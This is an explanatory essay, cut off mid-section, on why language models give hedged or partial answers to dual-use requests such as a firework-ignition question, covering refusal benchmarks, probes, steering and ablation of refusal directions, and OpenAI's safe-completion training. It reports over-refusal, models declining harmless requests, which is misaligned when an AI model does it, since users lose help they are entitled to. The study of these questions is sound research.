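# Hedged and partial answers to ambiguous requests, and what happens inside the model when it gives them

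## What hedged answers are and how a model's internal state is read

A hedged answer is a reply from a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, that falls between full help and refusal. OpenAI's article on safety training, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, illustrates why such replies exist with a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July, working on a school project, or building explosives, and the question reads the same in each case. Such a request is called dual-use because its answer has both a plausible legitimate use and a plausible harmful one. Dual-use requests are common in biology and computer security.

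OpenAI used to train its models to either comply with such requests or refuse them. Both options look poor here, because a full answer could help someone build a bomb, and a refusal is useless to the person whose display won't light. Many partial or hedged answers fall between the two, and models do give them.

| Form of reply | What the firework user would get | How much of the request it meets | Notice that something is missing |
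|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | The figures and the parts to buy | All | Nothing is missing |
| Caveated full answer | The same figures, plus a warning about burns and permits | All | Nothing is missing |
| High-level answer | A general account of how electrical ignition works, without figures | Some | Sometimes |
| Safer reframing | A list of questions to put to a licensed supplier | A neighbouring task instead | Sometimes |
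| Clarifying question | A question about whether this is a permitted display | None yet | Rarely |
| Refusal | An apology | None | Nearly always |

The rows between the first and the last are all hedged answers. They differ in how much information the user gets and, separately, in whether the user learns that something is missing. A user who is told that a high-level answer leaves out the figures knows to look for them elsewhere, but without that notice may think the answer is complete.

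A single reply can fit more than one row. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the article, shows how two OpenAI models replied to a detailed version of the firework question. The older model, o3, which had learned to either comply or refuse, answered in full, but it refused in one sentence when the researchers asked for the same information more bluntly. GPT-5 was trained with safe-completion, which rewards the most helpful reply that stays within limits on the content of the output. Its reply to the detailed version combined a refusal, a high-level answer and a safer reframing. It opened with "Sorry" and declined to give figures, then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

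### Where studies draw the lines

Researchers who count these replies use different categories. *XSTest* (2023), a test of whether models refuse harmless questions, sorts replies into full compliance, full refusal, and partial refusal, which covers any mixture of the two. A reply that only offers alternatives counts as a full refusal. *WildGuard* (2024), a set of moderation tools, uses only compliance and refusal. A full answer with warnings counts as compliance, as does a reply that refuses and then answers anyway. A reply that helps with half the request and declines the rest counts as a refusal. Under either scheme, GPT-5's firework reply would most likely get the same label as o3's one-sentence refusal.

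Papers define "partial compliance" differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a deliberately vague or incomplete reply that contains no refusal statement, and groups such replies with refusals. The nine models examined in that paper rarely produced them. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a reply that omits substantial parts and includes explicit hedging or caveats, and places it one step below full compliance. The definitions therefore differ on whether the reply signals that something is missing. A broader definition is more useful, covering any reply that gives some of what the user asked for and leaves some out, with or without notice.

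The measured refusal rate depends heavily on which replies count as refusals. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of replies, and adding partial compliance and non-responsive replies raised the figure to 47.3%. The paper's methods and results sections also define the headline refusal rate differently.

Estimates of how common hedged answers are vary even more. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found partial compliance in only 4% of replies from 16 models. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals in replies from 20 models. On average, 54% of replies reframed the request into a safer task, 22% stayed on the topic at a high level, and 22% answered directly. Much of the gap comes from the prompts, since Li and colleagues used 200 plainly unsafe requests and Uppaal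 and colleagues used dual-use ones. Some of it comes from how replies are classified. Li and colleagues count a reply that substitutes a safer task as non-compliance, so they would not count many of the replies in that 54% as partial answers.

The hedged forms also differ in safety. An automatic judge in the study by Uppaal and colleagues rated 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct answers and 19% of the reframed ones. An answer that leaves out the procedure can still be unsafe because it can reveal the mechanism or the weak point.

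Automatic judges can mistake hedged answers for refusals. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in language models, a judge model labelled 218,901 replies as refusals, and a rule-based check flagged 36.5% of them as probably not refusals. The judge typically missed an answer inside a long hedge. Human annotators agreed with the check in 123 of the 138 flagged cases they reviewed, so the error is real, though the questions were not about dangerous topics. Li and colleagues sensibly classify a reply by what it does with the request, not by what it claims to do, because replies sometimes announce a refusal and then give an answer.

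### What the wording leaves open

The firework request is ambiguous to a human reader, but the model may not represent that ambiguity internally. A hedged answer could reflect an internal state of uncertainty about harm, or the model could have learned to answer this sort of request that way without being in such a state.

Harm uncertainty is doubt about whether help would contribute to harm, while harm severity is how bad that harm would be. A model could treat the firework user as almost certainly a hobbyist and still withhold the figures, because the harm would be grave in the rare case that the user is not one. That hedge would reflect harm severity much more than harm uncertainty.

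The text of a reply can't show whether the model weighed an uncertain risk or just matched the request to a category. The working notes that reasoning models write before they answer, known as a chain of thought, may not show it either. In the excerpt that Yuan and colleagues print, GPT-5 describes the firework question as "potentially facilitating" the construction of explosive devices, which sounds like doubt. In the next line it matches the request to what looks like a policy phrase, "Highly actionable instructions", and then lists what the answer should leave out. These notes could be read either way, which is why researchers are interested in the numbers computed inside the model.

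### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes a request as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the reply is finished. Between input and prediction, every token passes through a stack of layers, typically dozens.

Each token carries a long list of numbers, often several thousand, through that stack. This list is the residual stream, and its values on a particular run are the model's activations. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

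stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the numbers of one token at a time. Because the layers only add to a token's residual stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the stream as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. If some part of the model detects that a request concerns explosives, the residual stream is the natural place to look for that information.

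Researchers often read a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, when attention can already have gathered information from the whole request and the model has not yet written anything. This works well for refusals, which tend to show in the opening words, but less well for hedged answers. An answer about fireworks, for example, can run for two paragraphs before it leaves out the figures. Barez and colleagues list behaviour that unfolds over many tokens among the things that are hard to trace with current methods.

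### Probes and directions

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for harm, a researcher collects a few hundred requests, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. The classifier learns a weight for each activation, adds up the weighted values and turns the total into a score. If it also scores requests it wasn't trained on correctly, the activations contain information about harm.

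A probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flexible enough classifier can learn almost any labels. Careful studies therefore also train a probe on a control task with scrambled labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case from Voita and Titov in which accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. The tasks differed much more in how much description the probe needed to reach that accuracy, which was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

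Probe scores are also easy to misread when answers are hedged. If the firework request scores halfway between harmless and harmful, the model could be unsure, but the score could also reflect a limitation of the probe, whose training examples perhaps contained nothing like fireworks. A probe for uncertainty about harm needs examples labelled for uncertainty, which are harder to find than examples labelled for harm.

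Researchers also look for a direction, a line in the space of activations along which a property varies. They usually compute it as a difference of means. For refusal, this is the difference between the average activations on requests that should be refused and the average on requests that should be answered. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains its refusal directions this way. A new request's score is how far its activations lie along the direction.

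A direction built this way captures every difference between the two sets of requests, including unintended ones. Most requests that call for refusal are also harmful, so a "refusal" direction can capture harmfulness as well, although some later work finds that models encode the two separately. Barez and colleagues add that a working refusal direction may not be the only place where a model represents refusal. Because the direction is built only from refusals and full answers, nothing in its construction marks hedged answers as a separate state.

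### Steering, ablation and the difference between presence and use

Probing doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes three numbers and outputs their total. One unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and another holds the total. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly, but that unit makes no difference to the output, which comes only from the unit that holds the total. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) concludes more generally that a probe can reveal a correlation between activations and a property without showing whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions. A model could encode, in a form a probe can read, that the firework user's purpose is unclear, and then hedge for some unrelated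 reason.

To show that the model uses a direction, the researcher has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. Two common methods are steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, and ablation, which removes the direction from them. If h is the activations, r is the direction scaled to length one and α is the strength, steering replaces h with h + αr, and ablation replaces h with h − (h·r)r.

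In a toy example, the stream has only two numbers, and the refusal direction points along the first. A request with activations (3, 4) scores 3 for refusal. Steering with strength 2 gives (5, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4). Ablation sets the first number to zero for every request, so that number gives later layers no information about the request.

Suppose someone had a candidate direction for "unsure about harm". If removing it turned the hedged firework answer into a full answer or a flat refusal, that would be evidence that the hedge depends on it. The experiment needs a control, because any damage to the stream may change the output. One option is to remove one randomly chosen direction instead. If that disturbs the answer just as much, the original result doesn't show that the hedge depends on the candidate direction in particular.

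A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the behaviour may survive because the model holds the same information elsewhere or reaches the same output by another route. Steering, in contrast, can work for the wrong reason, because the added numbers may shift several properties at once or act through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A direction that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another. Misleading success is a bigger problem for hedging than for refusal. Refusals are fairly distinctive, so a clumsy intervention is unlikely to produce a fluent one by accident, but it could easily make a model's prose vaguer, and a vague answer about fireworks looks a lot like a cautious one.

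## Four explanations for a hedged answer and how to tell them apart

Suppose a model answers the firework question by explaining electrical ignition in general terms, without figures. At least four processes inside the model could produce that reply.

The uncertainty explanation is probably the one most people would reach for. The model hedges because it is internally unsure whether helping would do harm. A hobbyist and a bomb-maker could both have typed the question, and more training data wouldn't reveal which of them did. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, call this underspecification uncertainty, meaning doubt that arises because the user hasn't supplied enough information. They write it as a mixture over the tasks the user might have in mind. For a request x, a next token y and a finite list of tasks t, the mixture is

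P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) P(t | x)

where the sum runs over the tasks. If the model gives real weight both to "light a display" and to "build a bomb", a general answer is a sensible compromise, because it gives the hobbyist something and the bomb-maker little. A clarifying question makes sense too. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022), in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, a review of how neuroscientists look for uncertainty in the brain, describe a hiker who moves closer to a steep slope before deciding whether to cross it. Asking the user about permits would serve the same purpose.

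The people who train a model can't be sure who will be asking either, but they can decide in advance how it should answer. For example, they might choose to have questions about igniting explosives answered in general terms, without figures. A model trained on that rule only has to recognise the type of request, which it can do with complete confidence. This category explanation attributes the doubt to the trainers rather than the model, and it accounts well for hedges that look alike from one request to the next. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a similar habit with clarifying questions. A model may ask for information it already has because its training data contained that question in similar conversations.

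The style explanation assumes even less, because the model doesn't have to assess harm or even recognise that the request is dual-use. Human writing about fireworks is full of warnings about burns and permits, so a model that learned to predict text will tend to produce such warnings when the topic comes up. Later training may strengthen the habit if raters prefer a cautious tone. This explains caveats and vague wording better than it explains a reply that leaves out only the dangerous figures, since leaving out only those requires some distinction between dangerous and harmless content.

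The conflict explanation is that the model has a strong signal to help and a strong signal to refuse, and it hedges because neither overrides the other. A reply that opens with an apology and then offers a checklist fits this well. The model needn't be uncertain, since it could register with confidence both that the user sounds legitimate and that the topic is off limits. In another version, the model reaches a firm judgement about harm, but its reply doesn't follow that judgement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which proposes tests for whether a model has anything like beliefs, points out that a model's output depends on more than its beliefs.

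The four explanations are compatible. In a single reply, the warning about burns could come from style, the missing figures from a category rule, and the closing question from real doubt about the user. Doubt could also lead the model to class a request as dual-use and give the response it learned for that class, in which case the uncertainty and category explanations would both be correct. It is therefore better to ask how much each process contributes to a particular kind of hedge than to look for a single explanation.

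### Why a middling harm score is not a sign of doubt

A model that is unsure whether a request is harmful and a model that is sure the request is moderately harmful can look the same to a probe. Let p be the probability that helping leads to harm and s the size of that harm. Expected harm is then p × s, and the variance of the harm is p(1 − p)s². Three requests can have the same expected harm:

| Request | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Variance | Entropy |
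|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| C | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 0.29 bits |

Suppose request A is certain to cause a moderate harm, while request B has an equal chance of causing twice as much harm or none. A probe whose score tracks expected harm would give both 0.5, so a researcher who takes a middling score as evidence of uncertainty would be wrong about A.

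Request C, which puts numbers on the earlier case of the firework user who is almost certainly a hobbyist, shows why the choice of measure matters. C has by far the largest variance, because the formula squares the size of the harm. Entropy, which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely, is highest for B. Walker and colleagues note that entropy ignores how far apart the possible outcomes are and count this as a possible disadvantage, but it is an advantage here because a measure of harm uncertainty shouldn't change with the severity of the harm. Variance also separates A from B, but with it we would mistake caution about a grave, unlikely harm for doubt.

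Uncertainty about harm, measured as entropy, also follows a different pattern from expected harm. If the size of the harm stays the same while its probability goes from 0 to 1, expected harm rises steadily. Entropy rises from 0.47 bits at a probability of 0.1 to 1 bit at 0.5, then falls back to 0.47 bits at 0.9. A signal that keeps rising as requests become more likely to be harmful is therefore a harm signal, even if a researcher has labelled it uncertainty.

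Even then, uncertainty can be defined in different ways. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed its options to two, either that an outcome always happens or that it never does. This learner is as uncertain as it can be if uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining options, but has almost no uncertainty if it means the number of options left. The same would be true of a model that had concluded such firework users are either all harmless or all dangerous, so researchers who report finding harm uncertainty should state which quantity they measured.

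### Ambiguous prompts, uncertain models and unsure probes

A prompt is ambiguous if its wording fits more than one purpose. Ambiguity is a property of the text, whereas uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues stress, is a property of an observer's beliefs. In their scheme, a hidden state of the world produces an input, and the observer infers the state from the input using its own assumptions about how states produce inputs. Here the hidden state is the user's purpose and the input is the prompt. A model that assumes practically everyone who asks about fireworks is a hobbyist would have little doubt about the user's purpose, even if human readers found the prompt ambiguous.

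This makes it risky to label prompts as ambiguous or clear, train a probe on those labels and call the result an uncertainty detector. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a property as the original sentence does. If the wording reveals the ambiguity, a powerful enough probe can recover it from the activations even if the model hasn't detected it.

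Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answer that the accessibility of the information matters more than its total amount. An encrypted document and its plain version contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain version is any use to a reader without the key. Their method trains one probe on a baseline together with the activations and another on the same baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference is what the activations add:

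added information = performance(baseline + activations) − performance(baseline + zeros)

For harm uncertainty, the baseline could include plain word embeddings and labels for topic and severity. If the baseline alone reaches 70% and adding the activations raises that to 82%, the activations contribute 12 points that those features don't explain. If a much smaller model's activations give the same signal, that would suggest the probe is detecting properties of the prompt.

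Even a positive result could mean only that the model has registered the ambiguity. The philosopher Harding's criterion, as Herrmann and Levinstein summarise it, is that a representation of a property must be able to misrepresent it. The most informative cases would then be those where the model's reply follows the signal although the signal is high for a request that human readers find clear, or low for one they find ambiguous.

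A probe's output can also be uncertain because the probe has been trained on too few examples. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) uses olives to distinguish this from uncertainty in the concept itself. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, because the concept of fruit has unclear boundaries. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket" may also be about 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but in this case because they have seen only one example.

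An ordinary probe gives a single score, so it can't distinguish a request on a fuzzy boundary from one unlike the examples it was trained on. Wang and colleagues instead fit a distribution of classifiers to the labelled examples and look at how they disagree. If nearly all of them score the firework request close to 0.5, it sits on a fuzzy boundary. If half score it near 0 and half near 1, the average is still 0.5, but the probe has seen too few requests like it. This method can rule out a lack of similar examples as the reason for a middling score, but it can't separate request A from request B, since nearly all the classifiers in a well-trained harm probe could score both at 0.5.

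### Five tests

Given those distinctions, the explanations make different predictions. The tests below borrow from neuroscience and the philosophy of belief, where researchers also have to decide when an internal signal represents what they think it does.

A basic test is whether a probe can decode the doubt signal when topic and severity are held fixed. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human traits to models, warns that a probe for deception may really respond to high-stakes vocabulary or role-play framing. A probe for doubt about harm could likewise respond to the word "explosive". *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) sets the standard that a probe's score shouldn't depend on a related property once the target property is fixed. The probe should also clearly beat the scrambled-label control from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

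Holding the topic fixed requires matched prompts. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses 450 pairs that share a topic and a similar framing but differ in whether the requested action is harmful. A study of doubt would need sets of three, such as requests about the same firework charge with a plainly harmless purpose, a plainly harmful purpose, and no stated purpose. The uncertainty explanation predicts that the signal peaks when no purpose is stated. The category explanation predicts that the signal marks membership of a class and doesn't vary with the degree of doubt within it. The style explanation predicts that little remains to decode once the wording matches. The conflict explanation predicts high scores for helping and refusing at the same time, with or without doubt.

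Researchers can also add context that settles the user's intent. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, offer a way to measure the effect. They generate several clarifications of an unclear input, run the model on each clarified version and pool its predictions. The entropy of the pooled predictions then splits into two parts:

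total entropy = disagreement between clarifications + average entropy within each clarification

The firework request could have two equally likely clarifications, one in which the user runs a licensed town display and one in which the user wants to hurt a neighbour. If the model always answers fully in the first case and always refuses in the second, the total is 1 bit, and all of it comes from the ambiguity that the clarifications remove. If it gives the same general answer in both cases, the total is 0, as expected under the category and style explanations. If it flips between answering and refusing under each clarification, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from the ambiguity, which suggests conflict.

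A changed reply in this test doesn't prove that the model was in doubt, because a category rule can include context, for example that licensed professionals get the figures. A model could also reasonably stay in doubt after a user mentions a licence, because anyone can claim to have one. A stated harmful purpose is more likely to settle the doubt, since users have little reason to invent one. If the context settles the matter, the doubt signal should fall either way, while the harm signal should fall if the purpose is harmless and rise if it is harmful.

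Intervening on the signal gives more direct evidence of causes. The intervention should change the model's doubt without changing expected harm, which moves request B towards request A. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) sets two standards for such a change. It should be complete, fully transforming the property it targets, and selective, leaving other properties as they were. Separate probes, trained on different data, check both. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention that does nothing gets a perfect score for selectivity but zero overall. For hedged answers, the properties to protect include expected harm, severity, topic and the general vagueness of the prose.

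Canby and colleagues also distinguish between erasing a property and replacing its value with another. Replacement is better for testing doubt because erasing the signal leaves it unclear how doubtful the model now is, while giving it the value of a settled request yields a definite prediction. If the uncertainty explanation is right, the model should hedge less when doubt is lowered and more when it is raised. The other three explanations predict that changing doubt alone has no effect. However, the conflict explanation predicts that changing the help signal or the refusal signal should shift the reply toward help or refusal.

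If the uncertainty explanation is right and the signal represents doubt about harm in general, a probe trained on firework requests should also help predict hedging in biology or computer security. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement uniformity. They cite probes for truth that were trained on sentences without negations and stopped working when negations appeared, which suggests that those probes had found something other than truth. A category signal should carry over only to areas where training taught the model the same class, and a style signal should fail once the vocabulary changes. Failure to carry over is weaker evidence than success, because a model could track doubt about harm piecemeal, as Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it could track truth.

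Repeated sampling requires no access to the model's internals. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) measures a model's intrinsic uncertainty by how often it gives conflicting answers to the same question, and the uncertainty in its wording by how decisive the text sounds. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) draws the same distinction and notes that measures based on internal representations could replace sampling. When the uncertainty is about whether a request is harmful, the researcher should sample the model's judgement of the request as well as its reply. Conflicting judgements are better evidence of uncertainty than the replies are, because a model with a stable 50% doubt might give the same cautious reply every time.

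Sampling also can't trace variation between replies back to variation in the model's initial reading of the prompt. A language model's activations at the end of a fixed prompt are essentially identical on every run, because randomness enters only when the model picks its next token. In neuroscience, by contrast, researchers can show the same image repeatedly and test whether natural variation in brain activity predicts variation in behaviour. To run a similar test on a language model, researchers would have to measure the activations during the reply or use paraphrases of the prompt.

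| Test | Uncertainty | Category | Style | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode doubt with topic and severity fixed | Signal peaks when the purpose is unclear | Signal marks the class, not the degree of doubt | Little left to decode | Help and refusal signals both high |
| Add context that settles intent | Doubt falls; full help or refusal replaces the hedge | Hedge stays unless the context changes the class | Caveats stay while the topic stays | Hedge fades only if one signal weakens |
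| Change doubt with expected harm fixed | Hedging rises and falls with doubt | No change | No change | No change from doubt alone |
| Transfer to new domains | The same signal predicts hedging | Works where training taught the class | Fails when the vocabulary changes | Help and refusal signals may transfer |
| Sample one prompt repeatedly | Harm judgements conflict; replies may be steady | Judgements and replies are steady | Caveats recur whatever the judgement | Replies swing between helping and refusing |

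Uncertainty and category are the hardest pair of explanations to separate, because dual-use requests are by definition the ones whose purpose is unclear. A probe that detects the category will therefore score well on any dataset that contrasts ambiguous requests with clear ones. Requests where only one of the two is present are more useful. A hedge on a textbook dual-use question from a user whose purpose is not in doubt favours category, while a hedge on an unclear request of a kind that no training policy covers favours uncertainty.

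In theory, the intervention test best separates the explanations, but it depends on having found the right signal first. It also needs a finer measure than whether the reply counts as hedged. If lowering doubt removes the closing question but leaves the warning about burns, a simple count of hedged replies would record no change, even though the closing question depended on doubt.

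## How training produces partial answers

The category explanation assumes that trainers decide in advance how a model should answer dual-use requests. OpenAI has described its safety training in enough detail to show where in the process that decision is made and how much uncertainty it allows for.

### From refusal training to safe completion

Yuan and colleagues argue that refusal training wrongly emphasizes when to refuse instead of which outputs would be dangerous. As a result, o3 answered one wording of the firework question and refused another. On a subject like virology, policy writers must either forbid all answers or risk allowing dangerous detail.

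OpenAI trained o3 with deliberative alignment, a refusal-based method in which a model learns to reason about written content policies before it replies. Safe-completion training keeps that method's two stages but changes what the model learns in each.

In the supervised stage, the model learns from examples built from safety-related prompts. Each prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has a written specification of which outputs are safe. The researchers attach the specification to the prompt, instruct a reasoning model to consult it, and record the chain of thought and the answer. A judge model that also has the specification filters out unsafe answers. The researchers then train the model to produce the recorded reasoning and answer from the prompt alone, so it has to learn the policy well enough to apply it without seeing the specification.

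Under deliberative alignment, the attached instruction told the model to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training gives the model three options. It answers directly when the request is purely harmless. It gives high-level guidance without operational detail when the content is restricted but not disallowed. It refuses, with a short reason and some alternatives, when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

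These conditions all concern content, and none specifies how sure the model should be about the user, which fits the category explanation. The training example that Yuan and colleagues print fits it too. A user asks whether they can pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds in their bag. The chain of thought matches the request to "highly actionable instructions on evading law enforcement or facilitating theft", cites the policy against this, and plans the reply. GPT-5's notes on the firework question also contain the words "Highly actionable instructions", so the model was probably reproducing policy language it had learned in training. It may still have been unsure about the user, but the wording of those notes is therefore only weak evidence that it was.

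In the reinforcement stage, the model writes its own replies and two reward models, which are models trained to score text, rate each reply from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that follows the policy perfectly, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked (direct helpfulness), or if it serves the user's underlying goals through good alternatives or a well-explained refusal (indirect helpfulness). The reward is the product:

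r = h × s

The model gets no reward for a dangerous answer, however helpful, and little for a safe but bare refusal. The reward models score only the final reply, given the prompt, so the model gets no extra reward for expressing doubt in its chain of thought.

OpenAI also rewrote the policy behind the safety score for illicit behaviour. The old policy required a refusal whenever a prompt asked for, or closely resembled a request for, advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A model may therefore give a broad overview of well-known methods that car thieves use, but not a usable procedure. The one exception is that users who state a harmful purpose, such as wanting to blow up a building, should get a courteous refusal even if the policy would otherwise allow a high-level answer. The user's intent thus still affects which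 reply is correct, although OpenAI calls the method output-centric.

### How a partial answer can be optimal without any doubt

An illustrative example, with invented scores, shows how the product can favour a partial answer. Suppose a reply can contain any amount of detail d, from 0 for none to 1 for everything the user asked for. Let helpfulness equal d and safety equal 1 − d², so that each extra detail costs more safety than the one before. The reward is

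r = d(1 − d²) = d − d³

The slope of this curve is 1 − 3d², which is zero when d = 1/√3, or about 0.58.

| Detail | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even with exact values for both scores, a model would still do best by giving a little over half of the detail. The calculation doesn't use any probabilities, including the probability that the user is dangerous.

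A model can also be in doubt without hedging. Suppose a refusal-style grader gives 1 for the right choice between a full answer and a refusal, and 0 for anything else. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a full answer being right, its expected reward is 0.6 for answering, 0.4 for refusing and 0 for a mixture, so it answers in full despite considerable doubt. In these examples, whether the model hedges depends on whether hedging earns a reward.

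The best amount of detail also depends on how severe the harm is. If safety falls four times as fast, as 1 − 4d² with a floor of 0, the best value of d drops to 0.29. If it falls a third as fast, as 1 − d²/3, the full answer is best. A model trained on such a reward would give vaguer answers on more dangerous subjects, and an observer could easily mistake that vagueness for uncertainty.

The example leaves out indirect helpfulness, which can change the result. If a checklist for firework suppliers scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.5, more than any row in the table. Rewards like this would encourage the safer reframings that made up most of the replies in Uppaal and colleagues' dual-use tests, though other kinds of training could too. OpenAI hasn't published the real curves, so the arithmetic shows only that a model can give a partial answer without being uncertain,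 and GPT-5 may still be uncertain when it gives one.

### Why a model may learn to represent intent anyway

A representation of uncertain intent could still help the model earn a higher reward. The reward models score the reply together with the prompt, so the same level of detail can score differently depending on the prompt's cues about the user. A model that uses those cues should score higher than one that relies on topic alone.

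The example can be extended to show this. Suppose half of the requests that look like the firework question are harmless in the grader's view, so that any amount of detail scores 1 for safety. The other half are restricted, with safety equal to 1 − d² as before. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart has an expected reward of

½ × d + ½ × (d − d³) = d − 0.5d³

The best amount of detail is now about 0.82, with an expected reward of 0.54. If the model treated every such request as restricted and stayed at 0.58, its expected reward would be only 0.48. Learning how often such requests are harmless therefore raises its expected reward.

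However, that isn't quite a reason for the model to represent uncertainty. The formula d − 0.5d³ also gives the reward for a request that is certain to be restricted but only half as dangerous, with safety equal to 1 − 0.5d². Training would push the model towards the same reply in both cases. For any given reply, the expected reward depends only on the average safety score, so the model needs to estimate that average but not how widely the possible scores are spread. A harm probe similarly has trouble distinguishing a certain moderate harm from an even chance of a larger one.

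The reward doesn't require the model to work out the likelihood and the severity separately, but the model might still do so before combining them, since different cues bear on each. A user's stated job is some evidence about likelihood, while the chemical they name is better evidence about severity.

Clarifying questions are harder to explain with this reward. A question is valuable mainly because the user's reply leads to a better answer later, but the reward, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, scores a single model response. A question about permits would get whatever score the helpfulness model gave it. If a safe-completion model asked more questions as the user's purpose became less clear, the reward alone would not explain this, and doubt about intent would be a more plausible cause.

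### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the kind of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although these differ in many other ways.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and each model replied to each prompt four times. A reasoning model labelled the intent of each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each reply safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe replies from 1 to 4.

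| Intent | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness of safe replies | GPT-5 Thinking against o3: safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher with safe completion | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

OpenAI treats the improved safety on dual-use prompts as the important result, but the malicious prompts are more informative about why models hedge. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the rise to replies that offered cautions, safer alternatives and permitted information where the refusal-trained model had refused. Malicious prompts state or strongly imply a harmful purpose, so there should have been little doubt about the user. Training seems to have replaced refusals with hedged replies even where intent was fairly clear,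 which favours the category explanation over the idea that hedges mostly express doubt about the user.

The gain is less impressive than it looks because the rating scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so replacing refusals with alternatives raises the score almost by definition. The intent classifier was also biased towards caution and labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious, so some of the hedges in the malicious group may have been responses to requests that were actually ambiguous.

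Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grader. Three to five people judged each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart, and found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. However, on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the automatic grader found the safe-completion model slightly less safe than its counterpart. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to additional failures that are probably minor.

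The failures became milder overall. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies reached moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair shifted in the same direction. A refusal-trained model that misjudges a prompt gives the whole answer, whereas a model that aims for a high-level answer may only include one detail too many. The replies changed roughly as we would expect from the reward. But the researchers didn't examine either model's activations, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the hedging model had learned to estimate anything about the user.

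### What users and reward models prefer

Before safe completion, training may have discouraged partial answers. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people in the United States to rate 3,840 replies to potentially sensitive questions. Each participant used four chatbots, one for each type of safety concern, and asked each chatbot two questions. Participants were assigned a harmless motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives but not those with malicious motives. For the rest, the chatbots did the reverse.

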